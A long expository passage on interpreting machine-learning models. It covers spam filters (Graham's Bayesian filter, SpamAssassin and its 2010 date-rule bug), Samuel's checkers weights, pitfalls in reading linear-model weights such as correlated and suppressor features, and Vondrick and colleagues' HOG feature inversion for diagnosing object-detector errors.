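The change also caused a new kind of false alarm. The filter flagged a legitimate email to Graham from someone in Egypt as a Nigerian scam because it was written entirely in capitals. The 2002 version would have let it through because it ignored capitalization. Graham found that the new filter counted the capitals again with every word, even though writing in capitals is a single property of an email. He treated false alarms as bugs to fix one at a time, which he could do because the tokens were readable.

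### Does a probability mean more than a score?

Graham's main argument for his method was that "you know what you're measuring". SpamAssassin, a free filter, gave an email points for each suspicious property. Nobody knows what such a score means, he wrote, including the filter's developer, so nobody can say how many points an email should get for the word "sex". A probability can be wrong, but it is clear what it means and how to combine it with others. In his own mail, "sex" had a spam probability of .97 and "sexy" one of .99. By Bayes' rule, an email with both words and no other evidence has a 99.97% chance of being spam.

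This argument works better for single tokens than for whole emails. The formula treats words as independent, but an email that contains "sexy" is more likely to contain "sex", so the formula overcounts the evidence from the second word. Robinson makes this point about "sex" and "porn" in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*.

The formula also ignores what proportion of a person's mail is spam. Peters (2002) showed in *python/nondist/sandbox/spambayes GBayes.py,1.7,1.8* that it agrees with the standard calculation for independent words only if half of all mail is spam. If only a tenth of someone's mail is spam, the odds that an email is spam start at 1 to 9. A combined probability of .90 multiplies those odds by 9, which gives an even chance. Graham left the proportion out because it changed from hour to hour in his own mail.

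Tests showed that an extreme score did not mean the filter was right. *Spamprob combining* (Peters, 2002) reports that on 20,000 legitimate emails and 14,000 spam, every mistake made with Graham's formula had a score of almost exactly 0 or 1. The spam full of programming words fits this pattern, since its sum of −35.3 corresponds to a probability of about one in two quadrillion that it was spam.

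Testing can give a score meaning. Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file*, from a later version, records that its developers set the points so that a threshold of 5 would flag roughly one legitimate message in 2,500. From this, a user can get a practical idea of what 5 points means, at least for mail like the developers' test mail.

### SpamAssassin's itemised reports

SpamAssassin also showed the reasons for its decisions, in some ways better than Graham's filter did. *Learning Spam* (Massey, Thomure and colleagues, 2003) describes it as a linear model that combined several hundred handcrafted yes/no features. The developers first set the weights by hand and later used a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of weights, keeps those that sort the training mail best, and varies them further.

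In September 2002 another programmer gave SpamAssassin a spam that SpamBayes had missed. Peters (2002), in *There Can Be Only One*, reproduced the report, which needed 5 points for a verdict of spam:

| Rule that fired | Points |
|---|---|
| Claims you can be removed from the list | 4.3 |
| Date is 24 to 48 hours before the email arrived | 2.7 |
| Malformed "From" address | 2.2 |
| Passed through a blacklisted mail server | 2.2 |
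| Message ID has no @ sign | 1.7 |
| Invalid date format | 1.6 |
| No "To" line | 1.4 |
| Message ID breaks the email standard | 1.2 |
| A header entirely in capitals | 1.1 |
| List removal information | 1.0 |
| Link to a likely spammer's address | 1.0 |
| Medium score for spam phrases | −0.1 |
| Total | 20.3 |

The report lists every rule that fired, including any that counted against the verdict, and the points add up to the total. Peters went through it line by line to see what SpamBayes lacked. SpamBayes had no code to catch the malformed address, no way to use the gap between the two dates, and no token for a missing "To" line. He still expected it to do better by learning, because it used clues "nobody would ever dream of teaching it".

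SpamAssassin later added a word-based filter as one more rule. In an example from Apache SpamAssassin's *Why do the message score and the number of stars show something*, that rule contributes 5.0 of an email's 8.6 points, more than any other. It is also the least explained, because the report gives the probability, 0.9985, but none of the words behind it.

### A rule that went out of date

One SpamAssassin rule, FH_DATE_PAST_20XX, had the description "The date is grossly in the future." It matched any email whose date header contained "20", then a digit from 1 to 9, then any digit, which covered every year from 2010 to 2099. The developers wrote and scored the rule before 2010, when a legitimate email was very unlikely to match it, but from 1 January 2010 almost every new email did.

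Practitioners couldn't have found this problem in the training mail, since it all came from before 2010. They couldn't have found it in the weights either, because the genetic algorithm had assigned the rule about 3.5 points, which was reasonable for a rule that fired only on false dates in that mail. Someone had to read the rule's definition and notice that the dates it matched would eventually be real.

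People read the rule and reported problems with it. In *DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX overlaps with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX*, Uhlar (2008) complained in March that two rules added points for the same wrong date. SpamAssassin had four sets of points for different configurations, and in three of them the two rules together added more than 5 points, enough to mark an email as spam on its date alone. That November another user, Lee Maguire, commented on the same bug report that FH_DATE_PAST_20XX would start to match legitimate mail in 14 months. In June 2009 the developer Justin Mason changed the pattern to start at 2020, but only in the development version. In *SAY2K10 Doh*, Mason (2010) admits forgetting to copy the change to the version that people were using.

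So on New Year's Day 2010, ordinary emails started with about 3.5 of the 5 points needed to count as spam. Mason puts the false alarm rate at 2% over the first 13 hours. According to O'Shea's *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug* (2010), a corrected rule became available at around 19:00 UTC that day.

The itemised reports made the fault easy to trace. A user who looked at a wrongly flagged email would find a line such as "3.2 FH_DATE_PAST_20XX", followed by the claim that its date was grossly in the future, when the email was dated that same day. Grepular's *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* describes opening the rules file, seeing that the pattern covered 2010, and adding one line that set the rule's points to zero, which switched it off. The reports also helped when a repair failed. In the discussion under Apache SpamAssassin's *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later* (2010), one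 user had installed the new rule but kept seeing the old 3.188 points in the logs, and eventually found that a different program was running the filter and needed a restart.

Others in that discussion objected that starting the pattern at 2020 would only delay the problem by ten years. Whether a date is in the future depends on the current date, so the rule should have compared the two. SpamAssassin already had a better-written rule for this, and Mason expected the developers to delete the faulty one. He also wanted to stop the genetic algorithm from giving so many points to a simple rule unless a person had checked it first.

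## Reading the weights of a whole model

SpamAssassin's reports list the evidence about one email. To judge the whole model, people read all its weights together and ask whether they make sense. Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, did this in the 1950s with a program that played checkers.

### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. Each score was a weighted sum of features, which Samuel called terms. One term, piece advantage, measured who had more pieces left. Samuel fixed its sign himself because it defined the aim of the game. With the opposite sign, the program would have learned to give its pieces away. He also chose the other 38 terms, but the program found their signs and weights. It used 16 of them at a time and kept 22 in reserve.

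After each of its moves, the program compared its earlier score for the game with a new one, computed by looking ahead from the current position. If the score had risen, the earlier position had probably been better than it seemed, so the terms that had counted in its favour deserved more weight. For each term, the program kept a running correlation between the sign of the term's contribution and the direction of the change. It gave larger weights to terms with higher correlations and reversed the sign of any term whose correlation turned negative.

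After each move, the program also gave a mark to the term with the lowest correlation. A term with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top of the list replaced it. On average, the program replaced a term every eight moves, so a discarded term stayed out of use for 176 moves.

Samuel had the program print its 12 leading terms at frequent intervals. During the first 28 games, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with the opposite sign. Play improved over the same games, so better play was not evidence that the weights had settled. Samuel found that new terms were rising to the top on too little evidence. He slowed the replacement of terms to one every 32 moves, made several other changes and started again. This time the program detected after 13 or 14 games that many of its initial signs were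 wrong, and the weights began to settle after about 31 games.

Samuel published the leading terms after 42 games. These are four of them:

| Term | What it measures | Correlation | Weight | Times adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC 2 | A combination of mobility and control of the centre | 0.45 | −262,144 | 84 |
| KCENT | Kings on the central squares | 0.40 | +65,536 | 127 |
| ADV | Men in the fifth and sixth rows, minus men in the third and fourth | 0.19 | −256 | 739 |
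| BACK | Two key squares in the back row held, with no enemy kings on the board | 0.14 | −64 | 6 |

The weights exaggerate the differences between terms, because Samuel made them powers of 2. MOC 2's correlation is only slightly higher than KCENT's, but its weight is four times as large. The sign of BACK is also suspicious. Players usually hold those two squares to stop the opponent from getting kings, yet the program counted this against a player. It had adjusted BACK only six times, and had discarded GUARD, a broader measure of back-row defence, without adjusting it once.

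Samuel later trained the program on recorded games by masters, and *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) lists weights based on about 150,000 moves. He divided the game into six phases and gave each its own weights. GUARD, the term for back-row defence, was positive in the first five phases and had the largest weight in two of them. Advancing men still had a negative weight in every phase, and kings in the centre had a positive weight in every phase where the term was listed. These two signs had stayed the same under the new data and training method, but the sign for back-row defence had changed.

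By then Samuel had decided that a weighted sum was the wrong kind of formula. It gives a term the same importance regardless of the other terms, whereas the properties of a checkers position interact. He could add terms for combinations, but covering every pair of the 27 simple terms would take 1,404 combination terms, and he thought pairs were not enough. So he put the terms into small groups and had the program look up each combination of values in a table. In tests on masters' games, the weighted sum ranked the master's move above 63% of the alternatives and the tables ranked it above 74%. But the tables were much harder to read because they had 1,663 entries for each phase instead of 27 weights.

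The tables also disappointed him. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, an unfinished draft from 1980, he wrote that even players below master level had learned to lead the program into positions it played badly. He also wrote that his earlier work rested on two untenable assumptions, but the draft ends before identifying them. He most regretted that the program had never received the experts' reasoning or the importance they gave to each property of a position. It had to infer the weights from moves alone, and he called its improvement more "a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the method was good.

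### A procedure for checking weights

Someone who wants to read the weights of a linear model can take these steps:

1. Put the features on a common scale, usually by standardizing them.
2. Sort the features by the size of their weights, ignoring the signs.
3. Compare each sign with what an expert would expect, preferably written down beforehand.
4. Draw a new training set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and train the model again. Do this a hundred times or so and see which weights keep their sign and approximate size.
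5. Run an ablation. Remove a feature, retrain the model and measure how much worse it does on test data.

The resampling in step 4 would have shown that Samuel's early weights were unstable. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting weights at all if small changes to the data alter which features the model uses.

Retraining matters in step 5 because the other weights can change to make up for the missing feature. Samuel could skip retraining in 1967 because he computed each weight separately, much as Graham computed his token probabilities. Samuel kept only the terms with the largest weights to try to speed up play. Five terms were clearly too few, 15 were barely better than ten, and he found no benefit from using more than 20.

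Samuel also replayed the program's six worst moves from a match in which it had used 15 terms. Using 20 terms didn't help, but using 10 gave distinctly better moves in two cases. He suspected that many weak terms could together outweigh a good one. The evidence is thin, since testing only the 15-term version's worst moves favoured any other version. He acknowledged that the 10-term version might have made worse mistakes elsewhere.

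### Changing the units

Suppose a model predicts whether a parcel will arrive damaged. Its weight for the parcel's mass is 0.002 per gram, and its weight for the number of times the parcel changes vehicles is 0.5, so mass looks unimportant. Recording mass in kilograms instead raises its weight to 2, four times the weight for vehicle changes. The predictions stay the same, because a mass of 1,500 grams adds 3 to the score in either unit.

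Standardizing the features removes this problem. If the standard deviation is 500 grams for mass and 1 for vehicle changes, the standardized weights are 1.0 and 0.5 in either unit.

But standardizing makes rare features look less important. Say 1% of parcels have a "fragile" label, which adds 4 to the score. A yes/no feature that is present 1% of the time has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its standardized weight is only 0.4. The label comes last in the sorted list even though it can decide the prediction for a parcel that has it. Samuel noticed that most of his terms with high weights in 1967 were zero for most moves, but very useful when they weren't. People therefore need to look at both the raw and the standardized weights, and at how often each feature is present.

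### Features that nearly duplicate each other

Now suppose that the sender and the courier both record the parcel's mass in kilograms, and the model receives both numbers. It previously gave mass a weight of 2. When the two measurements agree, any two weights that add up to 2 produce the same score:

| Sender's weight | Courier's weight | Score if both record 1.50 kg | Score if they record 1.50 and 1.52 kg |
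|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| 5 | −3 | 3.00 | 2.94 |

The training program chooses between these rows based only on small disagreements between the measurements, so the result is largely due to chance. Someone who saw the −3 could conclude that heavier parcels are safer. Weights of 1 and 1 make each measurement look half as important as mass really is.

Many training programs add a penalty for large weights, and the type of penalty affects how the weight is divided between the two measurements. A penalty on the squares of the weights favours 1 and 1 over 2 and 0, since 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². A penalty on their absolute sizes is the same for both pairs, so it often leaves one measurement with most or all of the weight.

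Resampling the training data reveals this problem, because the individual weights vary from one training run to the next while their sum stays close to 2. Good predictions don't rule out the problem. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, a brain-imaging study that used 96 images, notes that correlated features make weights less stable without making the model perform worse.

Ablation can mislead people here. Removing either measurement does almost no harm because the other replaces it, so testing them one at a time suggests that mass is irrelevant. Removing closely related features together avoids this problem.

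Samuel gave one term, RECAP, the same definition as another, EXCH, to test whether what happened to a term depended on when it entered the formula. The program discarded EXCH after 445 adjustments, but RECAP does not appear among the discarded terms.

### Features that cancel noise

Neuroscientists often train linear models to recognise what someone is doing from scalp electrode recordings, then use the weights to infer which parts of the brain are involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues show in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013) that this method can identify the wrong parts.

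In their simplest example, one electrode records a brain signal plus noise from the heartbeat, and another records only the noise:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

Here are four measurements, with the signal present in two of them:

| Signal | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The best weights are 1 and −1, because subtracting x₂ from x₁ leaves exactly the signal. Yet x₂ by itself contains no information about the signal. It equals 4 once when the signal is present and once when it is absent, and the same is true of −3. Someone who read the weights as a map of the brain would wrongly conclude that both electrodes had picked up the signal.

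The usual checks don't catch this. Both features have the same units, and repeated retraining doesn't change the weights. Ablation makes x₂ look essential, and for prediction it is, because no threshold on x₁ alone can separate 5 and −2 from 4 and −3.

The uninformative feature can even have the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best model gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, although x₂ has a correlation of only 0.04 with the answer. The model's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the answer, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone. By their figures, standardizing the features would still leave x₂ with a little under half the weight of x₁.

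Statisticians call such features suppressor variables, and they occur outside brain research too. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Suppose healthy blood pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, and the disease adds 20. A sick person of 40 and a healthy person of 80 then both have a pressure of 140, so the model needs their ages to tell them apart. It gives age a negative weight to remove the normal rise in pressure with age. A doctor who checks the signs of the weights might think the model had learned that old age protects people from the disease, or might reject a good model.

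Samuel's 1967 weights were largely safe from this problem. He based each weight on how often that term alone favoured the master's move, so a term unrelated to good moves would have had a weight near zero. But this also meant his program couldn't learn to use one term to correct another.

### The proposed remedy and its critics

Haufe and colleagues propose to keep the model for making predictions, but to calculate a different number for each feature when interpreting it:

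aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, s) / Var(s)

Here s is the model's output, Var(s) is its variance, and Cov(xⱼ, s) is its covariance with feature j, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. In the table above, the output is x₁ − x₂, which has a variance of 0.25, a covariance of 0.25 with x₁, and a covariance of 0 with x₂. The weights of 1 and −1 therefore become 1 and 0, which correctly shows that only x₁ contains the signal. The researchers call these numbers an activation pattern.

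They tested the method on simulated recordings from 64 channels, where they knew which ones contained the signal. Over 100 datasets, the logistic regression weights correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalties on large weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the type of penalty, while the activation patterns reached at least 0.96. Across the datasets, every version of the model consistently gave large weights to an area that contained noise but no signal. But the covariance of each channel with the correct answer, which requires no model, recovered the true pattern about as well as the activation patterns did.

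*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) objects that the activation pattern can highlight a feature the model doesn't use, because the pattern depends on the weights only through the model's predictions. For example, a third electrode might also record the signal, but in a model forced to give it a weight of zero. Its readings would still rise and fall with the output, so it would get a high value in the pattern. A neuroscientist looking for the signal would want to know about this electrode, but an engineer trying to explain a wrong prediction could waste time on it, because it contributed nothing to the score.

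The examples also don't show how often suppressor variables get large weights in practice. A suppressor can get a large weight only when it shares noise with an informative feature. Brain recordings are especially prone to this, because neighbouring sensors pick up much of the same activity. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, say that weak signals and the large number of features also make weights hard to interpret in this field.

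If standardized features are uncorrelated, the weights are proportional to the activation pattern, so people can read the weights as either. Haufe and colleagues say features in brain data are hardly ever uncorrelated. Words in emails are often correlated too. In their 2024 paper, Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model, including one that shows a curve for each feature, without knowing how its data arose.

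### Weights and causes

The weights of a linear model show what it computes even when the features are correlated. If someone changes one number in the feature vector and leaves the rest alone, the score changes by exactly that feature's weight times the size of the change. This is what an engineer needs to know to trace a wrong prediction.

A change in the world, however, may alter several features at once. In the electrode example, a stronger heartbeat raises x₁ and x₂ equally, so the score stays the same even though neither weight is zero.

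The reason for a weight also matters when people check a model for discrimination. Suppose a hiring model gives some weight to an applicant's sex. Haufe and colleagues point out that it might be using sex to predict job performance, or it might be removing an irrelevant difference between men and women from another feature, such as a test score. In the second case, deleting sex from the model would leave that difference in the predictions. People can't tell from the weight alone which explanation is right, so they have to investigate how sex, the test score and performance are related.

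A feature's weight does not show whether changing that feature would change the outcome. A model that predicts flu would probably give body temperature a positive weight, because flu causes fever. Medicine that lowers a patient's temperature would also lower the model's score, but the patient would still have flu. Activation patterns have the same limitation. *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) uses them to interpret a model of bone strength and states that they are not causal effects. Murdoch and colleagues suggest treating the relationships found in a model as causal hypotheses that researchers can test with experiments.

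## Tracing an image detector's false alarms to their cause

Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues open *HOGgles* (2013) with a photograph in which a detector had marked a patch of sea water as a car, with a high score. They wrote that researchers often couldn't explain such failures. Some blamed the features, some the training photographs and some the learning algorithm.

The right repair depends on which of these is at fault. If a patch of sea and a real car have the same feature vector, no choice of weights can separate them, as with the holiday spam and the school's invitation, and only different features would help. If the vectors differ but the training photographs included few patches like this one, more photographs should help. Training photographs can also contain misleading clues, such as a tag on pictures of horses. If the photographs do show the difference and the detector still misses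 it, the learning method is at fault, perhaps because its formula is too simple.

The detector was a deformable part model, one of the best kinds of detector at the time. For each kind of object, it had a coarse template of the whole object and finer templates of its parts. Each template was a set of weights for HOG features, which record how strongly brightness changes in each direction in each region. The detector tried the templates at every position and scale, added up the weighted features, and subtracted a penalty for parts that were out of place. An engineer could list each feature's contribution to the score, as Graham did for the words in an email, but nobody could tell from thousands of HOG entries what the sea had in common with a car.

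### Sorting errors by type

In *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (2012), Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai took a different approach that needs no access to the features. They looked at where a detector's false alarms fell. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of about 10,000 Flickr photographs in which people had drawn boxes around objects of 20 categories. A detector has to draw its own box around each object, and the box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one is 50 pixels to the right of the other, they share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000. The overlap is 0.33, so the detection counts as a false alarm even though it found the object.

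Hoiem and colleagues sorted false alarms into four types:

- *Poor location*: the box overlaps an object of the right category by at least 0.1 but less than 0.5, or repeats an earlier detection.
- *Similar object*: the box overlaps something from a related category, such as a cat when the detector is looking for dogs.
- *Other object*: the box overlaps an object from an unrelated category.
- *Background*: everything else.

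For each category, they examined as many of the most confident detections as there were real objects, so a perfect detector would have had no false alarms among them. These are the results for a deformable part model:

| Detector for | Poor location | Similar object | Other object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (average) | 17% | 51% | 10% | 22% |
| Vehicles (average) | 36% | 30% | 11% | 23% |
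| Furniture (average) | 19% | 17% | 35% | 29% |
| People | 56% | 10% | 12% | 22% |
| Cars | 53% | 21% | 6% | 20% |

Detecting a car in sea water is a background error. Only one in five of the car detector's top false alarms was of that type, and more than half came from badly placed or repeated boxes around real cars.

Hoiem and colleagues measured how much each type mattered using average precision, or AP, the usual score for detectors. To compute AP, researchers sort all the detections from most to least confident. At each correct detection, they calculate the precision, which is the fraction of detections up to that point that are correct. AP is the average of these precisions over all the real objects, with zero for any object the detector missed. Suppose the photographs contain two chairs, and a detector's first and third detections are correct. The precision is 1/1 at the first chair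 and 2/3 at the second, so the AP is 0.83. Removing every background error would have raised AP by only about 0.04 for vehicles and 0.02 for animals. Placing boxes more accurately or confusing similar objects less often would have helped more.

Some errors suggested a cause. The bottle detector often marked people, whose outlines resemble a bottle's. HOG tolerates small shifts in an edge's position, which helps a detector discard random background quickly, but Hoiem and colleagues thought this tolerance might make HOG too coarse to tell a cow from a horse. Other errors occurred because the detector lacked information it needed. A box around a cat's face is correct if the rest of the cat is hidden and wrong if the body is visible, but the pixels inside the box can be the same in both cases.

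But an error's type does not establish its cause. A dog detector might mark a cat because HOG loses the shape of the face, because the training photographs included too few cats, or because a weighted sum can't combine the evidence properly. Comparing two detectors didn't identify the cause either. The second detector that Hoiem and colleagues studied had texture features and an AP of 0.28 for cats, against 0.15 for the deformable part model. But it also used a more complex learning method, so the texture features may account for only part of the difference.

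### Putting people in place of the program

In *The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition* (2010), Devi Parikh and Lawrence Zitnick tried to separate the causes by giving people some of the program's work. If people did much better than the program with the same features and training examples, the learning method would be the weak point. They used five collections of images and ten learning programs, which received between 2 and 100 training examples per category. The features included histograms of colour and of texture.

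The people were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They saw each feature vector as a heat map, a grid of coloured squares with one square for each number. They never saw the images themselves, so they couldn't use what they already knew about what a forest or a bicycle looks like. After studying labelled grids, they assigned new ones to categories. For at least a sample of the settings, 25 people classified each test image, and Parikh and Zitnick reported the average for the most accurate quarter of the workers.

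Even these workers did consistently worse than the best programs and about as well as simple ones, such as a program that copies the label of the most similar training example. The workers' accuracy also levelled off after 4 to 16 examples per category, while the programs kept improving. On every collection where the programs did reasonably well, the choice of features affected their accuracy more than the choice of learning method or the amount of data. Parikh and Zitnick therefore suggested that people recognise objects better than programs mainly because they extract better features.

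One of their checks makes the comparison less convincing. They included some training examples in the test, and people were no more accurate on these than on new images. A program that looks for the most similar training example would have got all the repeats right. People apparently couldn't remember or match the grids well enough, so the experiment may have measured their skill with heat maps more than their ability to learn. The display also affected accuracy. On one task, people scored 34% when the numbers appeared as coloured bars and 50% with a heat map. In *Human-Debugging of Machines*, Parikh and Zitnick acknowledge this problem and say an ideal display would let people use their natural vision while still controlling what information they received.

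The most useful features in the 2010 study were those that human annotators had recorded for the PASCAL images, such as whether each object was round, was furry or had a head. Both the programs and the workers did much better with these than with colour or texture. But someone might mark an object as furry only after recognising it as a cat, in which case the feature contains part of the answer.

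In *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, Parikh and Zitnick (2011) had people take over single stages of a deformable part model that looked for human figures. The program first computes HOG features, then finds parts such as heads and legs, then checks whether they are plausibly arranged, and finally removes repeated detections. They used 50 photographs from the INRIA dataset and 100 harder ones from PASCAL. On its own, the program had an average precision of 0.71 on INRIA and 0.46 on PASCAL.

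Workers replaced the second stage by labeling each small patch as a head, torso, arm, hand, leg, foot, some other part of a person, or no person. The program then completed the remaining stages. Across the different combinations of people and program, people's part labels raised AP by up to 0.24 on the PASCAL photographs. Letting people use the whole picture and remove repeated detections raised it by up to 0.15. Having people judge the arrangement of parts made no consistent difference, so researchers who wanted a better person detector had little reason to work on that stage.

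The gain of 0.24 could come from features, learning or both, though, because the workers who labelled parts saw grey patches of the photograph, while the program had only HOG features. Another test comes closer to isolating the features. When workers saw pictures showing only gradient strength, corrected for local contrast, they found people much less accurately, especially in the PASCAL photographs. Removing colour or lowering the resolution had little effect on their accuracy. The gradient pictures kept the position of every edge, whereas HOG blurs these positions within each cell, so a person limited to HOG would presumably do even worse.

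### Turning HOG vectors back into pictures

Vondrick and colleagues wanted a display of the HOG vector that people could read with their ordinary vision, and decided to turn the vector back into a photograph. No exact method can exist, because many photographs have the same vector. They first tried to search for an image x whose HOG vector φ(x) was as close as possible to the given vector y, by minimizing

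‖φ(x) − y‖²

This expression is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors. A step-by-step search gave poor results, probably because it kept stopping at images that no small change could improve.

Their main method uses a paired dictionary, which is a collection of about 1,000 small image patterns and the HOG pattern that goes with each. It writes an image and its features as mixtures of these patterns:

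x = Uα

y = Vα

The columns of U are the image patterns, the columns of V are the matching HOG patterns, and α lists how much of each pair to use. Because α is the same in both equations, a program can find it from the features and then use it to build the image.

A toy dictionary with two pairs shows how this works. Each image has four pixels, listed as top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right. Each feature vector has two numbers, which give the change in brightness from left to right and from top to bottom.

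| | Image pattern | Feature pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Given the features (3, 1), the program finds that it needs three of the first pattern and one of the second, so α = (3, 1). It then mixes the image patterns in the same amounts:

3 × (0, 1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 0, 1, 1) = (0, 3, 1, 4)

This image and (10, 13, 11, 14), which is 10 units brighter everywhere, both have the features (3, 1). The features therefore give no reason to choose one over the other, and the program produces the first because of the patterns in its dictionary.

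To build the real dictionary, Vondrick and colleagues took about a million image patches and searched for the U, V and α that made this total as small as possible:

‖x − Uα‖² + ‖φ(x) − Vα‖², summed over all the patches

They also limited the sum of the absolute values in α so that each patch would use only a few patterns. Training took a few hours, and the trained program could reconstruct a picture in under two seconds. The dictionary covers areas of only five cells by five, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper, *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012). The program reconstructs anything larger in overlapping pieces and averages them.

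The method turned the patch of sea into a picture that looks like a car. Vondrick and colleagues also applied it to other confident false alarms from the person, chair and car detectors. Some person detections were cherries and some chair detections were buses, but every reconstruction they show looks like the object the detector was meant to find.

In another example, a photograph shows a man in a dark room, and the background looks black. The reconstruction shows a wall, a lamp post and a chair behind him. HOG corrects for contrast in each small region, so faint edges can come out as strongly as bold ones. Edges too faint for a person to notice may therefore together look like an object in the feature vector.

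### Could people read the pictures?

Before these reconstructions, researchers usually looked at HOG features in a diagram that draws short strokes in each cell, with brighter strokes for stronger gradients. Vondrick and colleagues tested the reconstructions and the diagrams on Mechanical Turk. They took 2,000 windows around objects in PASCAL photographs and asked workers to choose the right category out of 20, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. Three workers judged each window after passing a training course and an exam. PhD students in computer vision at MIT took the same test with only the diagrams.

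| Category | Workers, reconstruction | Workers, standard diagram | PhD students, standard diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 68% | 30% | 38% |
| Car | 59% | 36% | 39% |
| Chair | 39% | 12% | 17% |
| Bicycle | 31% | 41% | 44% |
| Cat | 20% | 14% | 29% |
| Average of all 20 | 38% | 19% | 23% |

The reconstructions doubled the workers' average accuracy, and workers who saw them did better than the PhD students who saw the diagram. Bicycles were an exception, probably because the strokes show the wheels' circles clearly. So before 2013, even experts who looked at every value in a HOG vector could name the object less than a quarter of the time.

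A picture can match the original photograph more closely and still be harder to recognize. Vondrick and colleagues compared the paired dictionary with a simpler method that searches a large database for windows with similar features and averages them. The simpler method's pictures correlated slightly better with the original pixels (0.67 against 0.64), but they were blurred, and workers identified only 28% of them.

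The object categories that workers recognised less accurately in the HOG reconstructions also tended to be the ones the detector did badly on, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between workers' accuracy and the detector's performance across categories. This fits the idea that HOG had lost the information needed to recognise those objects. But some categories may simply be harder, for example because the objects vary more in shape.

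### People as the classifier

Next, Vondrick and colleagues had people do the detector's job using its own features. They took about 5,000 windows per category from the detector's most confident detections, about 20% of which contained the object. For each window's reconstruction, 25 workers said whether it showed the object, such as a chair. The researchers used the share who said yes as the window's score and computed average precision from these scores. For chairs, they repeated the test with the original colour photographs.

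| Category | Detector, using HOG | People, using reconstructions | People, using photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Cat | 0.58 | 0.78 | not tested |
| Car | 0.87 | 0.83 | not tested |
| Person | 0.79 | 0.69 | not tested |

Ranking the windows at random would give an AP of about 0.2. The AP values are higher than they would be in normal use because the test left out objects that the detector missed completely. The 2012 version warns in a footnote that the experiment can therefore show only which detector is better, not how good each one is.

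Vondrick and colleagues treated people as a perfect learning algorithm, and slides from their talk on *HOGgles* describe the results for people using HOG as "poor despite perfect learning". If people are perfect learners, the gap between 0.63 and 0.96 for chairs comes from information that HOG discarded, and a better learning algorithm could close the gap between 0.51 and 0.63. They concluded that the detector was close to the limit of what HOG allowed, with the most room for improvement on cats.

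The results for people and cars don't fit this assumption. A perfect learner with the same information as the detector could not do worse, but workers scored 0.10 lower than the detector for people and 0.04 lower for cars. Vondrick and colleagues regarded the result for cars as a tie. They attributed the result for people to humans being good at "fabricating people in abstract drawings". That is plausible, but it means the workers' scores depend on human habits as well as on the information in HOG.

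High human scores are easier to interpret than low ones. Workers beat the detector by 0.20 on cats and 0.12 on chairs, so the vectors contained useful evidence that the detector did not use. For these categories, the learning method or the training data was partly at fault. When workers do badly, HOG may have lost the information, the reconstruction may have failed to show it, or people may be bad at using it.

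### Were the features to blame?

Vondrick and colleagues concluded from the reconstructed false alarms that "the features are to blame", and predicted that these errors would probably persist even with more data or a better learning algorithm. This is a reasonable guess for the errors they reconstructed, but they can't establish it from the pictures alone.

Part of the resemblance arises because the detector gives a high score to any window whose HOG vector fits its weights. When Vondrick and colleagues turned the positive weights into pictures, these often looked like the object too. The most confident false alarms would therefore tend to look like cars whether the fault lay in the features or in the weights. A patch of sea that looks like a car in a reconstruction may still have a vector that differs from a real car's in ways that another model could use to tell the two apart.

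The dictionary also adds detail. It learned from real photographs, so it fills gaps with whatever usually goes with the gradients it receives. This is clearest with colour. When Vondrick and colleagues trained a dictionary on colour images, it often gave grass and sky the right colours, even though HOG doesn't record colour, and gave man-made objects arbitrary ones. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) describes the same effect in a neural network that reconstructs images and has to predict their colours from what it learned about natural images during training. A dictionary might also supply a plausible outline for a car in this way.

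Researchers can check a reconstruction by computing its HOG vector and comparing that with the original one. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) reports that, on 100 images, the normalized error was 66% for the paired dictionary and 28% for a method that searched directly for a matching image. The pictures that people judged were therefore only a loose match for the vectors the detector had used. Vondrick and colleagues had instead reconstructed a picture, computed the reconstruction's HOG vector and made a second reconstruction from that vector. They saw only a minor loss of fine detail, but two pictures can look alike while their vectors differ.

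The reconstructions also leave out detail that HOG preserves. Vondrick and colleagues ran a program for several days that drew random triangles and kept each one only if it improved the match. The resulting picture had sharper detail than the dictionary's. Workers who saw pictures like that might have rejected more of the false alarms.

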